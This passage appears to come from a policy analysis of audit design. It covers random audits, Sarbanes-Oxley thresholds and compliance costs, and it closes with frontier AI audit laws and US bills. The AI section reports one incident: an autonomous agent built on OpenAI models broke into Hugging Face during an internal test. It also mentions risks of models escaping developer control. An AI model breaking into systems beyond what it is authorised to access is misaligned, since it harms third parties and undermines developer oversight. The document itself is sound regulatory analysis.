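3. Analysts use the results to estimate how much tax each group leaves unpaid, and to update the formulas that score other returns.

The program accounted for only about 2 percent of the audited returns for 2014, but without it nobody could have tested the alternative rules for auditing tax credits. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits for their simulations. The study of OSHA's targeting also relied on random inspections. This is good evidence that random audits can reveal better ways of choosing targets, though there is less evidence that agencies then adopt them.

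A full round of universal inspections can serve the same purpose. If the hospital regulator had inspected only high-scoring trusts, its scores would have been very hard to test, because nobody would have known about the 43 poor performers in the safer bands. A regulator could inspect everyone once, check its risk scores against the results, and start targeting only if the scores are accurate enough.

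Random audits are much less useful in a small class. Suppose 4 of 40 firms are violating a rule and the regulator audits 4 firms at random. It has a 64 percent chance of picking no violators, and even if it finds one, it can learn little from a single case about what violators have in common. The method also depends on how well auditors detect violations, because when they miss one, the model is trained on data that wrongly labels the firm as compliant.

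### A light check for everyone, then a closer look

Another method is to check every firm lightly and spend the remaining effort on firms where the check finds something. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has overseen nuclear power plants this way since 2000, under its Reactor Oversight Process. The commission designed the process so that inspectors based at each plant carry out a standard set of inspections and the operator reports figures such as unplanned shutdowns every quarter. The commission gives each finding and figure a colour for its importance to safety, from green (least important) through white and yellow to red (most important).

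A published table sets out what happens next. A plant with only green results gets only the standard inspections. A white result brings an extra inspection to check that the operator has understood and fixed the cause. Worse or repeated problems lead to broader inspections of how the plant is run, and the commission can ultimately order it to shut down. Operators know in advance what a bad result will lead to, and unlike the outstanding schools, no plant can earn an exemption from the standard inspections.

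It is hard to tell how much the system has contributed to safety, because it covers every US plant and their performance was already improving before it began. Its best-known failure came early, in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The damage had developed over years while inspectors were based at the site, and the indicators had shown little sign of it. The deeper inspections came only after the workers' discovery, and the plant stayed shut for two years.

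In the example with 100 firms and a budget of 40 full audits, the result depends heavily on the light check. Suppose each check takes a tenth of the effort of a full audit, so checking every firm leaves enough of the budget for 30 full audits. If the checks flag 12 of the 20 violators and 18 of the other 80 firms, the regulator can fully audit all 30 flagged firms. A violator then has a 60 percent chance of a full audit, which has an 80 percent chance of finding the violation. With a $10 million fine, the expected penalty is $4.8 million, compared with $3.2 million under 40 random audits.

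If the light check is no better than chance, it flags 6 violators and 24 other firms. The expected penalty falls to $2.4 million, and the regulator would do better to skip the checks and choose firms for all 40 audits at random.

Ofsted's school inspections offer some evidence on how such checks perform. Since 2015, schools rated good or outstanding have usually had a short inspection that cannot change their rating. If inspectors find signs of decline, a full inspection normally follows within one or two years. In 2023/24, inspectors had doubts about 8 percent of the good schools and 32 percent of the outstanding schools that had short inspections.

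Most schools that prompted such doubts were still rated "good" or better at the full inspection. Ofsted suggests the early warning may have helped them improve. Some warnings may have been false alarms, and the figures do not distinguish these from real improvements. The delay before a full inspection can help a school that wants to improve, but it would be dangerous where a problem can cause a disaster within months. Inspectors turned only 1 percent of short inspections into full ones on the spot, because since 2018 they have needed a serious concern to do so.

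Covering everyone also takes money and staff. According to Schools Week's *Missed inspection targets and 5 more findings from Ofsted’s annual report*, Ofsted met a target of inspecting every school between April 2021 and July 2025 with the help of an extra £24 million. To meet it, Ofsted had to inspect some good schools earlier than it otherwise would have.

### Penalties that rise with the record

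A regulator can also inspect all firms in the same way but punish some more severely. The US Environmental Protection Agency does something like this with air pollution. Plants with repeated or serious violations can become "high priority violators", which brings larger fines and closer scrutiny until they fix the problem. As in Harrington's model, a plant then has a reason to comply beyond avoiding the immediate fine.

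Escalation can get the same repairs done with far lower fines. Suppose a plant's filter fails by accident and costs $3 million to replace. The owner cannot avoid a fine at the next inspection because the filter has already failed, so only the fine at the inspection after that can persuade the owner to replace it. If all fines are equal, they must exceed $3 million to have this effect, and every plant whose filter fails by accident pays that much at the first inspection. If the first fine is $100,000 and the second is $4 million, the owner replaces the filter after the first inspection and pays only $100,000 in fines.

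In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effect of treating plants differently according to their record, using a model of when plants invest in pollution controls and how the regulator responds. If the agency stopped treating them differently and collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep damage constant, it would have to raise fines by 519 percent. These estimates depend on how the model predicts plants would behave under a policy the agency has not tried.

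Escalation does not require targeted inspections. Blundell and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified two-period case in which the regulator inspects every plant in each period and finds every violation, and only the penalties depend on a plant's record. A law could therefore require an audit of every firm and still treat repeat violators more harshly, which would give firms the reward for good behaviour that critics say universal audits lack.

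A system that starts gently offers little protection when the first violation could be a catastrophe. It also depends on regulators keeping accurate records and following up. Regulators failed to keep accurate records for the Upper Big Branch mine, and Helland found that inspectors' extra attention after a violation lasted only about three months.

Regulators also have to enforce the harsher steps. Before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, workers had warned that it was unsafe and inspectors had ordered it to close. Blanc, drawing on an unpublished World Bank assessment that he worked on, says the owners ignored the order.

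## What universal audits cost, and who pays

In a class where most firms would obey the rules anyway, most of the cost of universal audits is spent on auditing those firms. In the earlier example, 80 firms had nothing to gain from a violation. At $500,000 an audit, fully auditing all 80 would cost $40 million a year. Forty random audits would include about 32 of them, at a cost of about $16 million.

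The auditor's fee is the most visible part of the burden, but it may not be the largest. The firm also pays for its staff's time and may buy software to keep the records auditors want. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) points out that these internal costs are hard to separate from ordinary spending, because the same people and software do other work too.

Delay can cost more than the audit itself. If a new product would earn $1 million a day, losing ten days of sales costs $10 million. An audit of last year's records causes much less delay.

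Auditors may also see designs, prices or code that a competitor would want. The risk of a leak is smaller when the findings stay with a regulator, as bank ratings do, than when the law requires a public report. A report can also become evidence against the firm. If a critical report raised the chance of losing a $50 million lawsuit by two percentage points, it would cost the firm an expected $1 million, though if the firm did hurt someone, the money would compensate the victim.

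Finally, audits cost the regulator money. Making firms hire private auditors moves some of this cost to the firms, but the regulator still has to pay to oversee the auditors.

### Why the smallest firms in the class pay most

Some audit work is the same for firms of any size. Suppose a law requires a yearly audit of every firm with at least $500 million in revenue, and each audit costs $5 million. That is 1 percent of revenue for a firm at that threshold and 0.01 percent for a firm with $50 billion in revenue.

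If the smaller firm's profit is 10% of its revenue, the audit takes a tenth of that profit. The audit also gives the firm a reason to stay small. With revenue just under the $500 million threshold, the firm earns almost $50 million. If its revenue grows to $520 million, it earns $52 million and pays $5 million for the audit, leaving $47 million. Growing does not increase its profit after the audit until revenue passes $550 million.

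Real audits cost more at larger firms because there is more to check. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) used an SEC survey of what listed companies spend on checking their financial controls, and found that the cost rose by about 0.46 percent for each 1 percent increase in the market value of a company's publicly held shares. If the cost of the $5 million audit grew with revenue in the same way, the $50 billion firm would pay about $41 million, or 0.08 percent of its revenue. As a share of revenue, the smaller firm's cost would then be about 12 times the larger firm's, instead of 100 times.

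Early GAO figures, reported in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, show a gap of similar size. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

### Auditing internal controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, requires one of the best-studied universal audits. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every US listed company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting each year. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion on them, but only at companies above a certain size. Smaller companies still need an audit of their accounts.

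The main threshold is $75 million in public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies above it had to comply from 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Later changes exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, as well as companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million.

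Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the early postponements to measure the cost of compliance. A company with a float of $76 million had to comply while a similar one with $74 million could wait, so differences between them should mostly be due to the rule. Ewens and colleagues cite Iliev's estimate that compliance raised audit fees by 98 percent, or about $132,000 a year for a company near the threshold. Iliev also found that compliance led companies to report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but on balance reduced the market value of small companies. His results cover section 404 as a whole, since the small companies could postpone their managers' assessments too.

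Losing the exemption now raises audit fees by a smaller percentage than it used to. GAO looked at 98 companies that lost it between 2019 and 2023. Their fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, that year and by $47,000 the year after. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, in part because some companies pay their auditor to test the controls early. The sample does not represent all listed companies, but a change in the audit standard could plausibly explain a fall in the relative cost. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced its original standard for these audits with one that left out procedures it considered unnecessary.

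Audit fees are much less than the total cost. Ewens and colleagues cite survey results in which companies with public floats between $75 million and $250 million reported spending a median of $510,000 a year on section 404, including $150,000 on the auditor's fee for testing controls. Companies that want an exemption have a reason to exaggerate these figures.

People involved in these audits disagree about whether the cost is still rising. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while its audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's evolving requirements, but PCAOB officials replied that the standard has not changed since 2007. Both could be right, because auditors who expect an inspection may do more than the standard requires. If so, the inspections that made auditors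 more careful also caused some of the extra cost.

### What exempt companies stopped finding

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption for small companies saved them about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some managers of exempt companies failed to disclose weak controls, and some left known weaknesses unrepaired. The researchers estimated that this reduced earnings by $719 million, and that hidden weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

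The two losses should not be added together, because an inflated share price harms buyers but benefits sellers, so much of the $935 million moved between investors. The lost earnings alone are still nearly twice the saving in fees, though the gap would be smaller if the savings included staff time at exempt companies.

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) cites a 2024 working paper by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues on the low-revenue companies that became exempt in 2020. Many of these companies dropped the audit, but the researchers found no significant decline in the quality of their controls or financial reports. One of their measures was the number of weaknesses managers disclosed, and Ge and colleagues had found that managers of exempt companies disclose too few. A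 company with little revenue also has fewer opportunities to misstate it, so the result may not apply to larger businesses.

Data on restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are also inconclusive. According to SEC figures reported by GAO, an average of 2.5 percent of small exempt companies made a material restatement each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies that had the audit. The rate was 4 percent among newly listed companies with a temporary exemption, but young companies would probably make more mistakes under any rule.

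The audit also misses many problems. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. In 34 percent of cases, the auditor had criticised the company's controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. In the rest, the auditor had given a favourable opinion.

### A proposal to raise the line to $2 billion

In 2011 SEC staff studied whether to reduce the burden on companies with public floats between $75 million and $250 million. They found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011).

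In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion would need the audit of controls, and a newly listed company of any size would be exempt for its first five years. About 1,596 more companies would be exempt, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. The SEC took comments until July 20, 2026, and has not yet adopted the rule. Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* suggests it could do so as early as the first half of 2027.

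About 81 percent of reporting companies would be exempt, but they account for about 6.5 percent of total public float. The SEC can therefore argue that the audit would still cover nearly all of the float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to oppose the current version of the proposal, objects that Congress designed these rules for public companies in general and that the full rules would apply to fewer than a fifth of them. He adds that Congress meant the exemption for newly listed companies to be temporary, whereas the proposal would make lighter rules the permanent default.

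The SEC expects the newly exempt companies to need the audit less than small companies do, because they are more established and are watched by more analysts and journalists. It concedes that their controls may be strong partly because auditors have been testing them. It also expects any decline to be gradual, since these companies had recent audits and some may keep paying for them, but a gradual decline would be harder for the SEC to notice.

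### Staying below the line

Bunching is an excess of firms just below a threshold. To measure it, researchers compare the number of firms of each size with the number they would expect if the threshold did not exist. Suppose that before a rule with a $75 million threshold took effect, 100 companies had floats between $70 million and $75 million, and 100 had floats between $75 million and $80 million. Afterwards, 140 companies were in the lower band and 60 in the upper one. About 40 companies appear to be holding their float down to avoid the rule.

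Researchers estimate the cost of complying from this pattern by looking for the largest company that would rather hold back than comply, because holding back costs that company as much as complying.

Companies cannot fully control their share prices, so the excess spreads over a range of values below the line. Ewens and colleagues therefore plot the share of companies with a float below each value, once for years with the rule and once for years without it, and measure the area A between the two curves. If f is the share of companies per $1 million of float near the line, the distance from the line to the largest company that holds back is roughly

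√(2A / f)

If 1 percent of companies fall within each $1 million of float and the area is 2, the distance is $20 million. Ewens and colleagues found a similar distance at the $75 million line, where the largest company to keep its float below the line would otherwise have had a float of about $95 million.

These companies reduced their float by paying larger dividends or buying back shares, and they borrowed to replace the money. Companies just below the line also released more bad news in the quarter when the SEC measures float, but not in the next one. They did not invest less. Ewens and colleagues concluded, using earlier estimates of the cost of excess debt, that complying with section 404 and the faster filing deadlines that began at the same line would have cost the largest of these companies $122,000 a year.

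The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), estimates that each of the three sets of rules it examines costs companies near its threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of their market value. The estimated total for the median listed company is 4.3 percent, with a range of 2.1 to 6.3 percent under other assumptions. The researchers also conclude that these costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of US listed companies.

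The bunching estimates measure net cost, after subtracting anything the company gains from complying, such as cheaper capital. This may partly explain why $122,000 is so far below the $510,000 in the surveys. The bunching estimates leave out benefits to everyone else, so they cannot show that a rule does more harm than good. They also depend on the estimated cost of extra debt.

Bunching can even be a sign that an audit works. Spain's tax agency has a special unit to monitor companies with revenue above €6 million. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found an excess of companies reporting revenue just below that line. The excess was larger in industries where sales leave more of a paper trail for the unit to check, so the companies seem to have been avoiding detection as well as paperwork. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that extending the stricter monitoring to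 smaller companies would substantially benefit society.

The absence of bunching is just as ambiguous. The excess of firms just below the $75 million line was modest and almost disappeared after 2009, even though the exemption became permanent in 2010. Cheaper audits may explain the decline, but firms that cannot easily control the measure the rule uses will not bunch, however much an audit costs.

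### What compliant firms get back

An honest company can gain from an audit because investors and customers cannot easily tell that it is honest. The SEC cites a 2009 study by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, which examined companies that had reported weak controls and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. The return investors required on these companies' shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of the opinion. For a company with $100 million of equity, that would be worth about $1.5 million a year, far more than the usual cost of the audit.

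Few companies should expect a gain that large. The companies in the study had just repaired their controls, so they had more to prove than a company whose controls were always sound. Investors may also have been rewarding the repairs rather than the auditor's signature.

Some exempt companies buy the audit voluntarily, and since 2020 investors have been able to identify them from a checkbox on the annual report. But many of the companies that became exempt that year stopped buying it, which suggests that it doesn't reliably pay for itself. The SEC acknowledges, however, that managers may turn down an audit that would benefit shareholders, for example because it would expose their own mistakes. Representatives of two credit-rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary audit would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, while another said it might not affect the rating.

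Audits can also find faults early. Random workplace inspections in California seem to have done so with no detectable loss of jobs. In a 2008–2009 survey that the SEC cites, company insiders said the benefits of the audit of controls outweighed its costs, especially once they had experience with it. Fewer people answered that question than the others, and those who had found the audit useful may have been more willing to answer.

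Tax enforcement seems to have similarly mixed effects. Ferguson, Hills and Krupa (2025), in *IRS Monitoring and Corporate Non-Financial Misconduct*, cite earlier studies that link closer IRS monitoring to cheaper capital, better financial reports and less self-dealing by managers. But in their own data, more closely monitored companies committed more violations of rules on worker safety, pollution and consumer protection. Ferguson and his colleagues suggest that managers who expect a larger tax bill cut spending elsewhere, including on safety.

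The pattern was concentrated among companies that were short of money and those that later paid large tax settlements. Ferguson and colleagues also found it using a 2013 cut in the IRS budget to isolate the effect of monitoring. If their explanation is right, much of the pressure comes from the extra tax, so a company that had already paid what it owed would have less reason to cut corners. Small firms are an exception. Ferguson and colleagues cite research by Belnap and colleagues in which random tax audits of small businesses sometimes preceded worse performance and may have threatened the survival of some.

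Another possible benefit of a universal audit is that rivals face it too. If proper safety checks cost $3 million and a competitor can skip them unnoticed, it can undercut a firm that pays for them. An audit that detects the omission removes this advantage. The argument is sensible, but the research on section 404 does not measure this benefit. The argument also fails for rivals on opposite sides of the threshold. In the revenue example, a firm with $510 million in revenue pays $5 million for its audit, while a rival with $490 million pays nothing.

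### Which costs come from auditing everyone

Some of these costs are unavoidable when every firm is audited. The regulator needs enough auditors for the whole class, and it cannot excuse a small firm with a good record, whereas an agency that selects its cases can. A size threshold exempts the smallest firms, but others may then limit their growth to stay below it. Selective programs that define their class by size have the same problem.

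The rest depends on how legislators and regulators design the audit: how many hours it takes, whether the firm must wait for the result and how much of the report becomes public. The PCAOB's 2007 revision reduced the work in each audit of controls without exempting any company. Congress reduced small manufacturers' costs for testing children's products but kept the tests for the most serious hazards.

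The jump in cost at the threshold can also be avoided. A firm's share of the audit cost could start at zero at $500 million in revenue and rise by one cent for each further dollar, reaching the full $5 million at $1 billion. A firm that earns 10 cents on each further dollar of revenue would still keep 9 cents, so the audit would give it no reason to stop growing at $499 million. The government could pay the rest, or the audit could start with a narrow scope and widen as the firm grows. A narrower audit costs less but finds fewer violations, so it would do less to deter firms just above the threshold.

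## Which AI developers must be reviewed, and under what rules

Laws on frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models, usually define the regulated class by how much computation goes into training a model. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), while the European Union sets it at 10^25, a tenth as much.

Training a model takes roughly six operations for each of its parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) for every token, or piece of a word, in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American threshold. A cluster of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take a little over three months to train it.

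The three states reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", which has trained a model above the line and had more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois counts income from any source in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' income. Google's advertising income alone would put it over the revenue threshold. A start-up that spends $2 billion of investors' money a year on AI but has only $100 million in sales would fall below that threshold.

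Federal bills also set spending thresholds. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer above 10^26 FLOP counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. The start-up would easily qualify as large. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

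### Developers, training runs and models

A law can require a review of the developer, of a training run or of a finished model. Suppose a company has its yearly audit in March, starts training a model in April, begins using it internally in September and releases it in November. The March auditors can check whether the company followed its safety procedures over the past year, but they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Reviewers of the training run would start in April or earlier, and might check who has access to the computers and who has authority to stop the run. A review before release would test the model in October.

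October may be too late if the model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

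None of the three state laws requires permission to start a training run. The EU comes closer, since a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The act goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

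The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that first earns more than $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029, and its duty to hire an auditor would begin that April. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could arrive well after the duty begins.

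The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires a large developer to:

- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year;
- publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it is released, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
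- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The audit need not cover the act's separate rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

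The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the act does not define. The report must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. A developer would probably meet the standard if it missed a publication deadline by a day, but probably not if it promised outside tests for bioweapons risk before every release and skipped them for its most capable model.

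If the company had never promised those tests, the auditor might have nothing to object to. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its use of outside testers, but the company chooses its own risk thresholds and most of its own safeguards. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, expects AI audits to involve judgments about whether safeguards work. Auditors in Illinois may make such judgments, but the act requires them to assess only compliance.

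The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor does not need a licence, the developer does not have to change auditors after some years, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

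Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can make them read this material on its premises and stop them from taking notes or making copies. These restrictions protect model weights and trade secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to compare documents over several weeks.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but normally has to explain what kind of information it removed and why. The two agencies can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it for the same reasons. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as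 long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

A developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to have an audit, breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report a serious safety incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

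### California, New York and the EU

California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire auditors. California has instead provided for a registry of AI auditors and for verification bodies that developers can use voluntarily. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as letting companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They say the state still needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

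In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed the following year nevertheless uses a compute threshold.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The argument is persuasive for safety frameworks, but the audit requirement comes only from Illinois. Other states may find it hard to follow Illinois. A Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds died in the state Senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White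 House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The EU combines outside tests of many models with targeted investigations. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can contest this and the Commission can designate smaller models. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

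The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, when a developer's information is inadequate or the model may pose a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

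### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a law requiring reviews of frontier developers by the start of December 2026. The main proposals differ over whether reviewers should examine companies or models, and how often:

| Proposal | Stage | Who or what it covers | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June | Frontier developers with more than $500m in revenue | Audits twice a year |
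| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Introduced in July | Above 10^26 FLOP, with the lower revenue and spending limits | Private audit every year |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Introduced in July | Above 10^26 FLOP, with the higher limits | The yearly audit, plus ongoing assessment with a report at least every six months |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November | Every covered model before release or after a substantial change | 30-day government review, with a possible 30-day extension |
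| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending | Regular reviews by registered outside evaluators |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. Independent organisations licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department would audit developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would be audited twice a year. The draft also included a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

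Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23. Its yearly audit closely resembles the Illinois one, except that the auditor would check only whether a large developer has followed its own framework. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the audit by promising very little.

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No laboratory test can settle that, and two competent verifiers could disagree widely, because the judgment requires weighing benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of mass death.

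The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

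The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding of risk. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and most other violations up to $1 million a day.

The bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, and its summary lists the Illinois act as a target. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version that would preserve state laws offering more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that the new version also adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which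 AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would send every covered model to the National Security Agency (NSA), which would check whether the model has dangerous cyber capabilities or could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. Understaffing the NSA would therefore weaken the review rather than delay every release. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

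Anthropic has an interest in its proposal because it would be one of the regulated companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, as in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and the company appeal.

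Some other bills focus on emergencies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before its session ends. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing.

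The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass Obernolte's summer bill before Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The bill it describes would give the Commerce Department's AI centre $100 million a year, which matches the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act. Neither looks likely to become law in its original form this year, because Trahan is rewriting the later bill and little time is left.

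### The voluntary alternative

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary reviews. An executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says this does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The NSA review in Gottheimer's bill could also last up to 30 days, but it would be mandatory.

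On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees to oversee safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so a company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

### How large the class could become

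Few companies now meet the Illinois definition. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those the law is likely to affect. The number of models is growing much faster than the number of companies that can afford to train them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 with more than 10^25. These are 90 percent ranges and depend on how fast companies increase their spending on computing.

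Suppose eight developers each release five new or substantially modified models a year. A law requiring an audit of each developer would mean eight audits, while one requiring a review of each model would mean 40 reviews. If each model review takes 30 days, a government agency would need at least three or four teams working all year, and more if the developers release models at about the same time.

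A fixed threshold will also cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Chips improve and budgets grow, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP that only a few companies could afford in 2025 may be routine by 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was only 14 to 16 models a year under a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. But it would release a model from review because a rival had trained a bigger one, even though the older model was no safer than before.

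### What a compute threshold misses

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on answers from a larger "teacher" model, which can transfer much of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, to improve the reasoning of several much smaller models. The Illinois act counts the computing used for a model's original training and later modifications, but does not mention the computing used to train a separate teacher model. A distilled model could therefore acquire dangerous abilities and still fall well below the computing threshold.

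More efficient training has a similar effect. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one, yet DeepSeek reported that the model performed nearly as well as leading American models at the time.

A developer can also use more computing power after training, by letting a model work on each question for longer or by running many copies together. The Illinois act closes part of this gap by counting reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but the computing power customers use to run the finished model does not change its classification.

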